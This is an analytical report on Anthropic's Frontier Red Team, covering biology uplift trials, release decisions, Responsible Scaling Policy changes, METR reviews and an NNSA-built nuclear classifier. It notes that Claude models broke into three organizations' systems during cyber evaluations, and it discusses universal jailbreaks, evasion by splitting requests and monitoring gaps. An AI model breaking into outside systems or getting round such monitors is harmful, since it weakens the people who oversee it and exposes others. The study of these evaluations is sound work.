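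The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have joined, requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). They must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but may choose who does the assessing. The same paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that in-house auditors expose sensitive information less than an outside firm would, but raise more doubts about independence. Anthropic's red team involves a similar trade-off. Its researchers can test unreleased models without the usual safeguards because they are insiders, which also gives outsiders less reason to take their word.

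The team falls short of this standard, but it is unclear how much that should count against Anthropic. Schuett found no high-quality studies showing that the three lines model reduces risk, although 75 percent of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organizations followed it. He took past scandals at companies using the model as weak evidence against it, and its continued popularity as weak evidence for it. Research on internal audit is somewhat more encouraging. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units.

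## Tests that inform how a model is released

The Frontier Red Team tests Anthropic's models, but it doesn't decide when or how the company releases them. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in force in 2025, the team wrote up its results in a capability report, which Alignment Stress-Testing, a separate safety group at Anthropic, then criticized. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer, made the decision. Jack Clark, whose organization the team belonged to, was not one of the decision-makers, so any influence he had on a release would have come earlier, through the researchers he hired and the tests they chose to run.

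### From a threat to a score

The process starts with a threat model. The Claude 4 system card, a technical document published with the release, describes two threat models for weapons. ASL-3 safeguards are meant for an AI model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make or obtain a weapon and use it. ASL-4 concerns help for state programs with moderate resources, for example in designing new weapons. Anthropic measures the help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Small improvements add up against a fixed baseline, whereas a comparison with last year's model might never look alarming.

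Most of the tests are "rule-out" tests. If a model fails one, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. "Rule-in" tests, which are meant to establish that a model has the ability, are harder to run and usually involve human volunteers. Some tests serve both purposes. On a set of long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent rules ASL-3 out and a score above 80 percent rules it in. A score in between means more testing is needed.

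Anthropic measures uplift in its biology trials by dividing the average score of people who used Claude by the average score of those who had only the internet. Its analysts estimated that an uplift of 5 or more in a real attack would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. To be cautious, Anthropic used similar limits for the trials, which test only written plans.

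The executives also rely on tests that the team doesn't run. Anthropic did no chemical testing of its own in 2025 and used analysis from the British and American government institutes. The US Department of Energy handled the nuclear side. Anthropic keeps some of the thresholds and results secret, though it gives the full assessment to its outside testers.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received the results of a controlled trial, which suggested that an unreleased version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They worked through the data for hours but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. TIME reported this in an investigation of the company, which Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarized.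 Logan Graham recalled the day for TIME, so the account comes at least partly from the team.

Anthropic ran the trial and published the scores in the model's system card. Anthropic employees and outside participants from Sepal, a contractor, each had 12 hours over two days to write a plan. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic decided beforehand that an average score of 80 percent among the people using Claude would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that scores below 50 percent would suggest mistakes in several key steps.

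Sepal's participants averaged 24 percent without Claude and 50 percent with it, and Anthropic's employees averaged 27 and 57 percent. Scores were therefore about 2.1 times as high with Claude in both groups, an uplift within the limit of 2.8. Results varied widely from person to person, and one employee scored 91 percent, but even the best plan had fatal mistakes.

Hvylya doesn't identify the result that alarmed the team. It could plausibly be the 91 percent plan, because that employee far exceeded the level Anthropic had set for the whole group's average. Anthropic also tested several versions of the model, and another version may have looked worse than the released one.

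After the delay, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ASL-2 safeguards, the level it had used until then. It also sped up work on classifiers and warned in the system card that its next model had a "substantial probability" of needing ASL-3. The team's results probably mattered more for that next model than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In its March 2025 account of the team's work, Anthropic argued that the testing "helps us move faster, not slower", because setting evaluation plans and thresholds in advance lets the company proceed with confidence. Anthropic didn't mention the ten days, but they are compatible with its argument, since a company with no agreed thresholds might have argued about a result like this one for much longer. Still, the argument was also convenient for a company in a race.

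### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had largely decided to use ASL-3 before it finished testing Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company chose to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice. Anthropic still needed the tests to determine whether Opus 4 required the stricter ASL-4, and whether Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with it, could stay at ASL-2.

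The main trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, and Deloitte again did the grading. The table shows Anthropic's results for both generations of the model.

| Model and participants | Average without Claude | Average with Claude | Uplift | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal participants | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 | ASL-2 |
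| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | ASL-3 |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the limit of 2.8 by this measure alone, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it couldn't rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable with so few participants. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both the 25 and 63 percent figures, and combining the extreme ends of the two ranges gives an uplift from about 1.3 to more than 6.

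Deloitte also revised its grading rubric between the two rounds, and under the new version Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53 instead of about 2.1. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well over the limit. This estimate is rough because a new rubric may not affect every model equally, but it suggests that the choice of rubric could matter as much as the difference between two models.

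Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one of the two long virology tasks, above the threshold for ruling in ASL-3, and 72 percent on the other, in the undecided range. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days with the model and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27 and no better than earlier models. It also failed to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use.

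Anthropic called the move to ASL-3 a precaution, wrote that it had not determined whether ASL-3 was required, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Goldman's summary of the decision was stronger. Perrigo (2025), reporting for TIME on the day of the release, was closer to Anthropic's position when he wrote, citing Kaplan, that the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists.

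The word "precaution" is open to question too. In its announcement, Anthropic said the RSP requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had made no such determination about Opus 4. The company was cautious in how it read the evidence, but its own policy then seems to have required ASL-3. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was similarly unsure how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had.

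Anthropic also applied the extra ASL-3 protections to a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said its testing informed that decision.

### What ASL-3 changed

The most visible change was a set of classifiers that monitor users' questions and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses of Claude into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to the threat. It then generated artificial examples of each group and trained language models on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

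Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions across many questions. An attacker would need help with many steps, so a method that worked for only one question would be of limited use. The company paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. It also let vetted organizations apply for exemptions, since some legitimate research resembles the work the classifiers are meant to block.

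The classifiers have a commercial cost. In an October 2026 reply to his critics, which thezvi reprinted, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that they still blocked so many legitimate questions that biologists joked about it and competitors used it in their sales pitches. He cited the results of biology uplift trials as one reason to keep them strict. If he is right, the team's trials have affected what Claude's users can do every day, and for much longer than the ten days in February 2025.

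The safeguards have also failed without anyone at the company noticing at first. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's latest assessment of its own risks. Because of the gap, the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even after tests show that a model needs a safeguard, someone has to check that the safeguard is working.

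### The engineers who ran the tests

A small sub-team ran the evaluations for the RSP, and its job postings show how its place in Anthropic changed. The earliest, *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)*, is undated but probably from 2024, and Anthropic filed it under Research. Engineers would design and run the tests and "determine when we cross an ASL threshold". The focus areas were weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy. In February 2025, Heaton described the Frontier Red Team's sub-teams as covering almost the same three areas.

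The job posting's "Research" label gives some support to the idea that part of the Frontier Red Team began among the researchers, which bears on where the team reported before 2025. If the engineers for the RSP tests started out in Research and joined the team later, that would explain why Heaton described his team as embedded in both research and policy. However, "Research" may be only a category for applicants, and the posting doesn't mention the Frontier Red Team.

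In 2024 Anthropic also had a separate group that managed the policy itself. According to Anthropic's job listing *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, the person hired would work with the Frontier Red Team on threat models and set up a routine for presenting test results and recommendations to "key decision-makers". So, at least on paper, the red team was not the only group that brought test results to executives.

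By mid-2025 the engineers were recruiting under the red team's name. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* described them as "the team behind" the RSP evaluations and referred applicants to the relevant parts of the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 system cards for examples of their work. The engineers would also contribute to the capability reports. A later version of the posting gave more attention to release periods. It described a group that went into "high-stakes execution mode" when Anthropic launched a model, and stressed that the group ran the tests as well as building them.

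Both versions exaggerated the engineers' power. Anthropic told applicants that their code or systems would determine whether models got released, but the tests on Opus 4 didn't decide its release on their own. The most important score was within the acceptable limit, but other results conflicted with it, and executives had to weigh them. The sub-team influenced releases by deciding what to measure and by making the measurements reliable enough to use in a hurry.

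The later posting came down from the jobs site Built In on 3 September 2025, perhaps only because Anthropic had filled the job. Anthropic's 2026 postings for the Frontier Red Team had different titles, and some of the team's recent projects have been defensive. Anthropic may have given the routine threshold tests to another group so the team could do more defensive work. But Anthropic still promised influence over top-level decisions in its 2026 cyber posting, and it is unclear who runs the threshold tests now.

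### The third version of the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the link between a bad test result and a halt. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that the company would soften the central commitment of its safety framework because unilateral pledges could not last when rivals made none. Kaplan told TIME, as quoted by The Next Web, that the company didn't feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

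In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models, of the kind the red team exists to detect, until it had safeguards that could contain them. A test result could therefore in principle stop a launch whatever competitors were doing. Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of dropping this promise in the third version of the RSP, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the new version a worrying result can still delay a release, but it depends more on what the executives decide at the time.

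According to Amodei, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against cyber attacks. In the meantime, it gave access to a limited group of partners who used the models for defense. According to The Next Web, the company said in April that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities during internal testing. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

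That was a much longer delay than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it came after Anthropic had softened its promise. It is good evidence that the company will still give up some advantage because of its test results. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to release a similar model, since Amodei was describing a period when he believed his company was ahead. He was also defending his record. Thezvi praised him for answering, but thought that other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases Amodei listed.

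Anthropic published its first Risk Report in the same month as the policy change. In these reports, the company makes its case for how much danger its models pose from each type of threat. They give outsiders more to examine than a safety level and a table of scores. They also involve more argument, because Anthropic has to combine tests, safeguards and judgments about its staff's experience into a verdict such as "very low".

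### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, has reviewed some of these arguments with access to unpublished material. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR to review it, and published both reviews.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw the text without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was fairly favorable to the second version, finding that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

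METR's 8 May review of the February Risk Report was harsher. It covered the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of the problem was a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

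METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. A model could greatly speed up AI development before that point, and this could also contribute to the danger. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

Still, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That absence is weak support, since a company that had automated some of its research might not announce it. METR reviewed the section again after Anthropic proposed changes and still found the support inadequate (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

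METR didn't assess biology or cyber tests in that review, so its criticism doesn't cover most of the Frontier Red Team's work. But Anthropic had used a staff survey before, for Opus 4 in 2025, when all the researchers it surveyed agreed that the model couldn't do the job of an entry-level colleague. That survey supplemented automated tests, which the model mostly failed. By August 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic then had less confidence in its finding that the risk was low. As tests saturate, the company has to depend more on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

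The August report may have had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not requested one for this report but should next time.

### Is there a sound way to test?

Stuart Russell doubts that anyone has a sound way to test such systems, and his doubt applies to this whole process. If he is right, the executives are basing careful decisions on numbers that don't mean much. Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked a narrower version of this question for the research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

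Anthropic concedes much of this. It called tests of dangerous capabilities "inherently challenging" and wrote that it wasn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. Its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model.

The best answer to Russell is that a rule-out test can work without measuring danger accurately, as long as it is easier than the real task. Someone who can't write a workable plan with two days and an unrestricted model is unlikely to do better with live materials and no grader, so a clear failure is informative even when the test is crude. This depends on the researchers having drawn out the model's full ability, as the experiment with Incalmo's added tools showed.

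Once a model passes one of these tests, the test can no longer show that the model is safe, though a pass doesn't establish that it is dangerous. By the time of Claude 4, Anthropic had given up on several tests for this purpose, including SecureBio's virology exam. After a model passes, the team needs rule-in tests, which are slow, expensive and small. Few companies seem to run them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a human uplift trial, one kind of rule-in test, for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic.

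For Opus 4, Anthropic dealt with the problem by responding to doubt about the model's danger as though the danger were real. This doesn't require a sound method of measurement, but the company must be willing to accept the burden of extra safeguards whenever it is unsure. A binding rule made that more likely, and Anthropic loosened the rule just as its test results were becoming less conclusive.

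Russell also doubted that the testing could be done safely. Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during cyber evaluations, which supports his doubt. The biology trials carried less of this risk because the participants only wrote plans.

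## Nuclear testing with the National Nuclear Security Administration

The US government tested Claude for nuclear weapons risks, much as the Frontier Red Team tests for biological and cyber risks. From April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, questioned Claude models in a secure environment to see whether they could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The findings are secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, built with NNSA's help, that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. Anthropic published scores from one small test of the classifier, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs on real conversations than the headline figure of 96 percent accuracy suggests.

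### Why the government did the testing

For biology, Anthropic can hire specialists and publish the standard it uses. For example, it set the threshold on SecureBio's virology exam at 22.1 percent, the human experts' average score. It can't do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the knowledge is classified. Anthropic wrote that the sensitivity of the information makes this testing "challenging for a private company acting alone".

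Suppose an Anthropic employee asked Claude how to shape a component of a bomb. Without access to classified work, the employee couldn't tell whether a confident answer was correct. The question itself could be sensitive, since a precise one reveals what weapon designers worry about. And if Claude's answer was correct, the employee might have information that the law treats as secret.

That law is the Atomic Energy Act. Under it, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers how the act might apply to AI and describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information.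 The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A language model trained only on public text could conceivably do something similar by combining facts that are harmless separately.

### The pilot, April 2024 to February 2025

NNSA began its tests with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic disclosed the work that November through Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which reported that the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA's testers looked for ways to use Claude for harmful nuclear purposes, such as developing a weapon. The secure environment presumably let them ask questions that they couldn't have typed into the public product.

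The pilot ran until February 2025, long enough for NNSA to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so at least some of the testing took place after the public could use it. NNSA's findings were therefore probably not a condition of release for these models in the way that the Frontier Red Team's biology results were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, after the pilot had ended, Anthropic said that NNSA was still helping it evaluate its models, though it didn't say which ones.

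The arrangement was voluntary. When President Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024 calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, NNSA had already been testing Claude for about six months.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want Claude working in a Top Secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in such environments, a broader purpose than checking whether it would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department was also becoming a customer. Anthropic (2025) announced in July that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would make Claude available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff for work that included nuclear deterrence. A department that uses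 a product widely has a good reason to test it thoroughly, but it also has some interest in finding it safe. There is no public evidence that this affected the tests.

### What the tests found

No published result supports the claim, made in some accounts of the partnership, that Claude did not leak nuclear secrets. Anthropic declined to disclose the pilot's findings because of their sensitivity, and told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The public record is consistent with NNSA having found nothing worrying, or having found weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed.

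Later events don't settle what the testers found. Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier, and they may have done so because the testers had seen something worth guarding against, but Anthropic often builds protections before it is sure it needs them, as it did with the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also kept releasing more capable models, which suggests that NNSA hadn't reported disastrous results, although the company might not have told the public if NNSA had.

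The word "leak" is also misleading, because a model can leak only what it learned in training, and there is no public sign that Anthropic trained Claude on classified material. The more useful question for NNSA was whether Claude could select, explain and combine public information well enough to save a weapons program time. Such help is called uplift, and Anthropic has published no nuclear equivalent of the trials it ran to measure uplift in biology.

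Other developers also published little about nuclear tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had disclosed. It rated Anthropic's reporting on biology and chemistry for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it listed open-ended assessments by biological, radiological and nuclear experts. Such assessments are more like NNSA's red teaming than an exam, and are just as hard for readers to check as the red teaming.

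### From a list of indicators to a classifier

After about a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff, so engineers could use some of the government's judgment without seeing the secrets it was based on. The list is the most concrete thing Anthropic is known to have received from the partnership.

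Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels nuclear queries in real time. To test it, they needed conversations with known labels. Real conversations were unsuitable because Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and NNSA couldn't share classified examples. So NNSA provided example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 synthetic prompts.

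Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes based on NNSA's comments and repeated the process. It called the gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project.

Some of the press misunderstood what the classifier does. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it could block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company*, also described an approach based on blocking. Anthropic's post describes a tool for labeling and monitoring conversations, and it treats discussions of nuclear energy as benign. The company called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards and said that it monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic. The biology classifiers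 that Anthropic introduced with ASL-3 three months earlier do block answers. If one of them wrongly flags a question, the user loses an answer, while a wrong nuclear label may only give Anthropic another conversation to review.

### What 96 percent accuracy means

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts in the test and produced no false positives (benign conversations labeled as concerning), and that 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. Axios first reported that the classifier had labeled 5.2 percent of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected the story to say that it had labeled 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign.

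These rates also imply the approximate makeup of the test, which Anthropic didn't state. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a miss. The errors made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the concerning ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of about 300, that is roughly 220 concerning prompts and 80 benign ones.

The figure of zero false alarms therefore depends on about 80 benign prompts, which is enough to rule out a very high false-alarm rate but not a moderate one. If the true rate were 3.7 percent, the classifier would still get through 80 benign prompts without a false alarm about one time in twenty. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if there are no errors in *n* attempts, then with 95 percent confidence the true rate is no higher than about 3 divided by *n*. That limit is about 3.7 percent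 for 80 prompts, and would have been 1 percent even if all 300 prompts had been benign.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, most flags can be wrong, because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Anthropic hasn't published the proportion that are concerning, so this example assumes 1 in 10,000. Of a million nuclear conversations, 100 would be concerning and 999,900 benign. A classifier that detects 94.8 percent of the concerning conversations would flag about 95. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 10,000 benign ones, so only about one flag in 106 would be correct. At 3.7 percent, it would flag about 37,000 benign ones. The table shows how the result changes with the rate.

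| False-alarm rate | False flags per million nuclear conversations | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Benign prompts with no false alarm needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 1 in 390 | about 80 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | about half | 30,000 |

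The 3.7 percent is an upper limit, and the classifier's real rate may be far lower, but the published test was too small to show which row of the table applies. To show that about half of the flags would be correct, Anthropic would have needed around 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. The estimates also depend on the assumed share of concerning conversations. If 1 in 100 were concerning, about half of the flags would be correct even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

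Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it depends on the share of prompts that are concerning. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a program that labeled everything benign would be 99.99 percent accurate. On Anthropic's test set, the same program would have been right only about a quarter of the time.

The detection rate is more reliable because it comes from about 220 prompts. The true rate on similar prompts is probably between 91 and 97 percent. A determined person might write different prompts, though, for example by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces.

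The tuning may also have inflated the scores. Anthropic improved the classifier over several rounds, and Axios wrote that the company had used synthetic prompts "to train and test" it. If the final test included prompts from earlier rounds, the classifier had an advantage that it wouldn't have with real users. Anthropic didn't say whether it had kept separate prompts for the final test.

### How it did on real conversations

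Real traffic soon proved more complex than Anthropic's synthetic prompts. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified these as harmless.

A second step of this kind is the natural way to reduce false alarms. If the review cleared 99 percent of the false flags in the table's worst row and kept all the correct ones, about 370 false flags would remain beside the 95 correct ones, few enough for people to read. Anthropic hasn't published figures for the step, so outsiders can't tell whether it performs that well. The Middle East conversations show that the step can help, but also that the true false-alarm rate is above zero.

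Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches misuse comes from an accidental test. Some of its red teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing, and the classifier flagged the prompts. The testers didn't know it was running, so they couldn't have adjusted their prompts to suit it. But Anthropic didn't say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, and their prompts were probably more obvious than a careful attacker's would be.

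Limited coverage reduces detection further. Anthropic didn't disclose what percentage of traffic it monitored. If it was a tenth, chosen at random, the classifier would check about 10 of the 100 concerning conversations in the example and flag 9 or 10 of them. An attacker who needed many conversations would be more likely to have at least one of them checked.

### Who can check the work

In the red teaming, NNSA chose the questions and saw Claude's answers, while Anthropic learned only what the agency was allowed to share. This is a strength, because Anthropic could not write an easy test for its own model. In the classifier test, Anthropic generated the prompts based on NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the labels. That test therefore measured how well the classifier agreed with NNSA's idea of a concerning conversation, but couldn't show whether that idea covers everything a weapon-maker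 might ask.

Anthropic chooses which real traffic to monitor, sees the flags and decides which of them are correct. Protecting users' data is a good reason to keep NNSA out of their conversations, but without access the agency can't confirm that the classifier works outside the test.

Outsiders can check very little because they have only Anthropic's three rates and a few anecdotes, not the prompts, the indicators or the red teaming results. Publishing the indicators could teach people how to avoid detection, so much of this secrecy is unavoidable. But Anthropic could publish the number of benign prompts, the share of traffic it monitors and the proportion of flags that survive review without helping anyone build a nuclear weapon.

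Other AI companies may be able to see more. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* brings member companies and outside specialists together to work on threat models, tests and safeguards, including for attacks on sites that process nuclear material. The Forum says it will publish material from this work only after careful expert review, because publishing it could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. A rival's engineers could be the best available check on Anthropic's classifier, but their assessment might never become public.

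### Doubts about the classifier

Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October article for WIRED, asked experts whether the classifier would work. The sharpest critic was Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". In a passage that the AI Now Institute republished, she argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

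Her argument also applies to the red teaming. If NNSA found that Claude couldn't help with a weapon, Claude might have lacked the necessary information. In that case, the result wouldn't be evidence that the testers had asked the right questions or that a later model would be safe.

The case of Phillips is the best argument against her view. He had no access to secrets either, and the government still thought his design dangerous enough to classify. But his design was only on paper, and a weapon also needs uranium or plutonium and people who can shape and assemble the parts. If those are the main obstacles, Claude's advice would matter less than the supply of material, and a classifier would matter less still. The disagreement is partly about how much of the difficulty is knowledge, much like the dispute about tacit knowledge in biology.

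Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, was less dismissive. He told Gault that the concern was worth taking seriously, though current models didn't worry him much in most cases, and he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which threats it was worried about. That would help outsiders judge the classifier, because a classifier meant to stop a curious amateur needs to recognize different questions from one meant to catch specialists in a state program.

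Anthropic's spokesperson replied that much of the company's safety work consists of building systems in advance to identify and reduce future risks, and that the classifier was an example. This answers Khlaaf only in part. It is a good reason to build a classifier before models become dangerous, because if the company waited for proof of danger, it might have to build one in a hurry. But it also implies that the classifier will be useful mainly in the future, when users may have more capable models and the indicators from 2025 may be out of date.

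### The Frontier Red Team's part

The Frontier Red Team's role in the partnership is not entirely clear. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's National Security Policy and Partnerships staff, spoke for the company when Axios reported the pilot in 2024, saying that the federal government had "unique expertise" needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks. Her counterpart was Wendin Smith, NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. Favaro's staff seem to have managed the partnership, and NNSA staff did the red teaming.

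Anthropic credited the classifier to its "Policy and Safeguards teams". "Policy" could include the Frontier Red Team, which was part of the policy organization at the time, but Anthropic usually names the team when crediting it, so the word probably means Favaro's staff. The full account of the classifier appeared on the Frontier Red Team's blog. That doesn't establish who did the work, because Anthropic explained in its shorter announcement that the blog carries research from the Frontier Red Team "and occasionally other teams at Anthropic". The red team's three physicists may have advised on the project, but there is no public evidence that they did.

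The NNSA partnership apparently worked without the red team at its center, even though nuclear weapons looked like the clearest case for putting the team beside people with government contacts. Anthropic could have kept Favaro's staff in policy, moved Graham's researchers to the research organization, and still had NNSA's testers and list of indicators. The contacts may have helped the red team in other ways, for instance by showing its members how government experts test a model, but Anthropic hasn't described such a benefit.

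The two groups have probably reported to different leaders since March 2026, because Favaro's staff were not among the teams that formed the Anthropic Institute. Favaro's staff may have stayed in the public policy group under Sarah Heck.

### The partnership in late 2026

The last clear public statement on the partnership dates from March 2026. President Trump had told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute that PBS traced to limits the company wanted on military use. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson didn't say whether the red teaming had stopped. NNSA staff have to use Claude to test it, so the review could plausibly have covered the tests.

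Relations between Anthropic and the Energy Department had recovered by the autumn, at least in science. On 8 October, according to its *Partnerships* page, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that involves all 17 national laboratories and aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The company probably wouldn't have committed so much if the department still refused to work with it. But the Genesis Mission is a research program, so the agreement doesn't show whether NNSA ever suspended its tests or has since resumed them. In an earlier announcement about the program, Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department, though that may mean only that the two had finished building it.

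On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for information up to Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. Anthropic also relied on Amazon Web Services for the 2024 pilot, but it is unclear whether Claude runs in the new environment.

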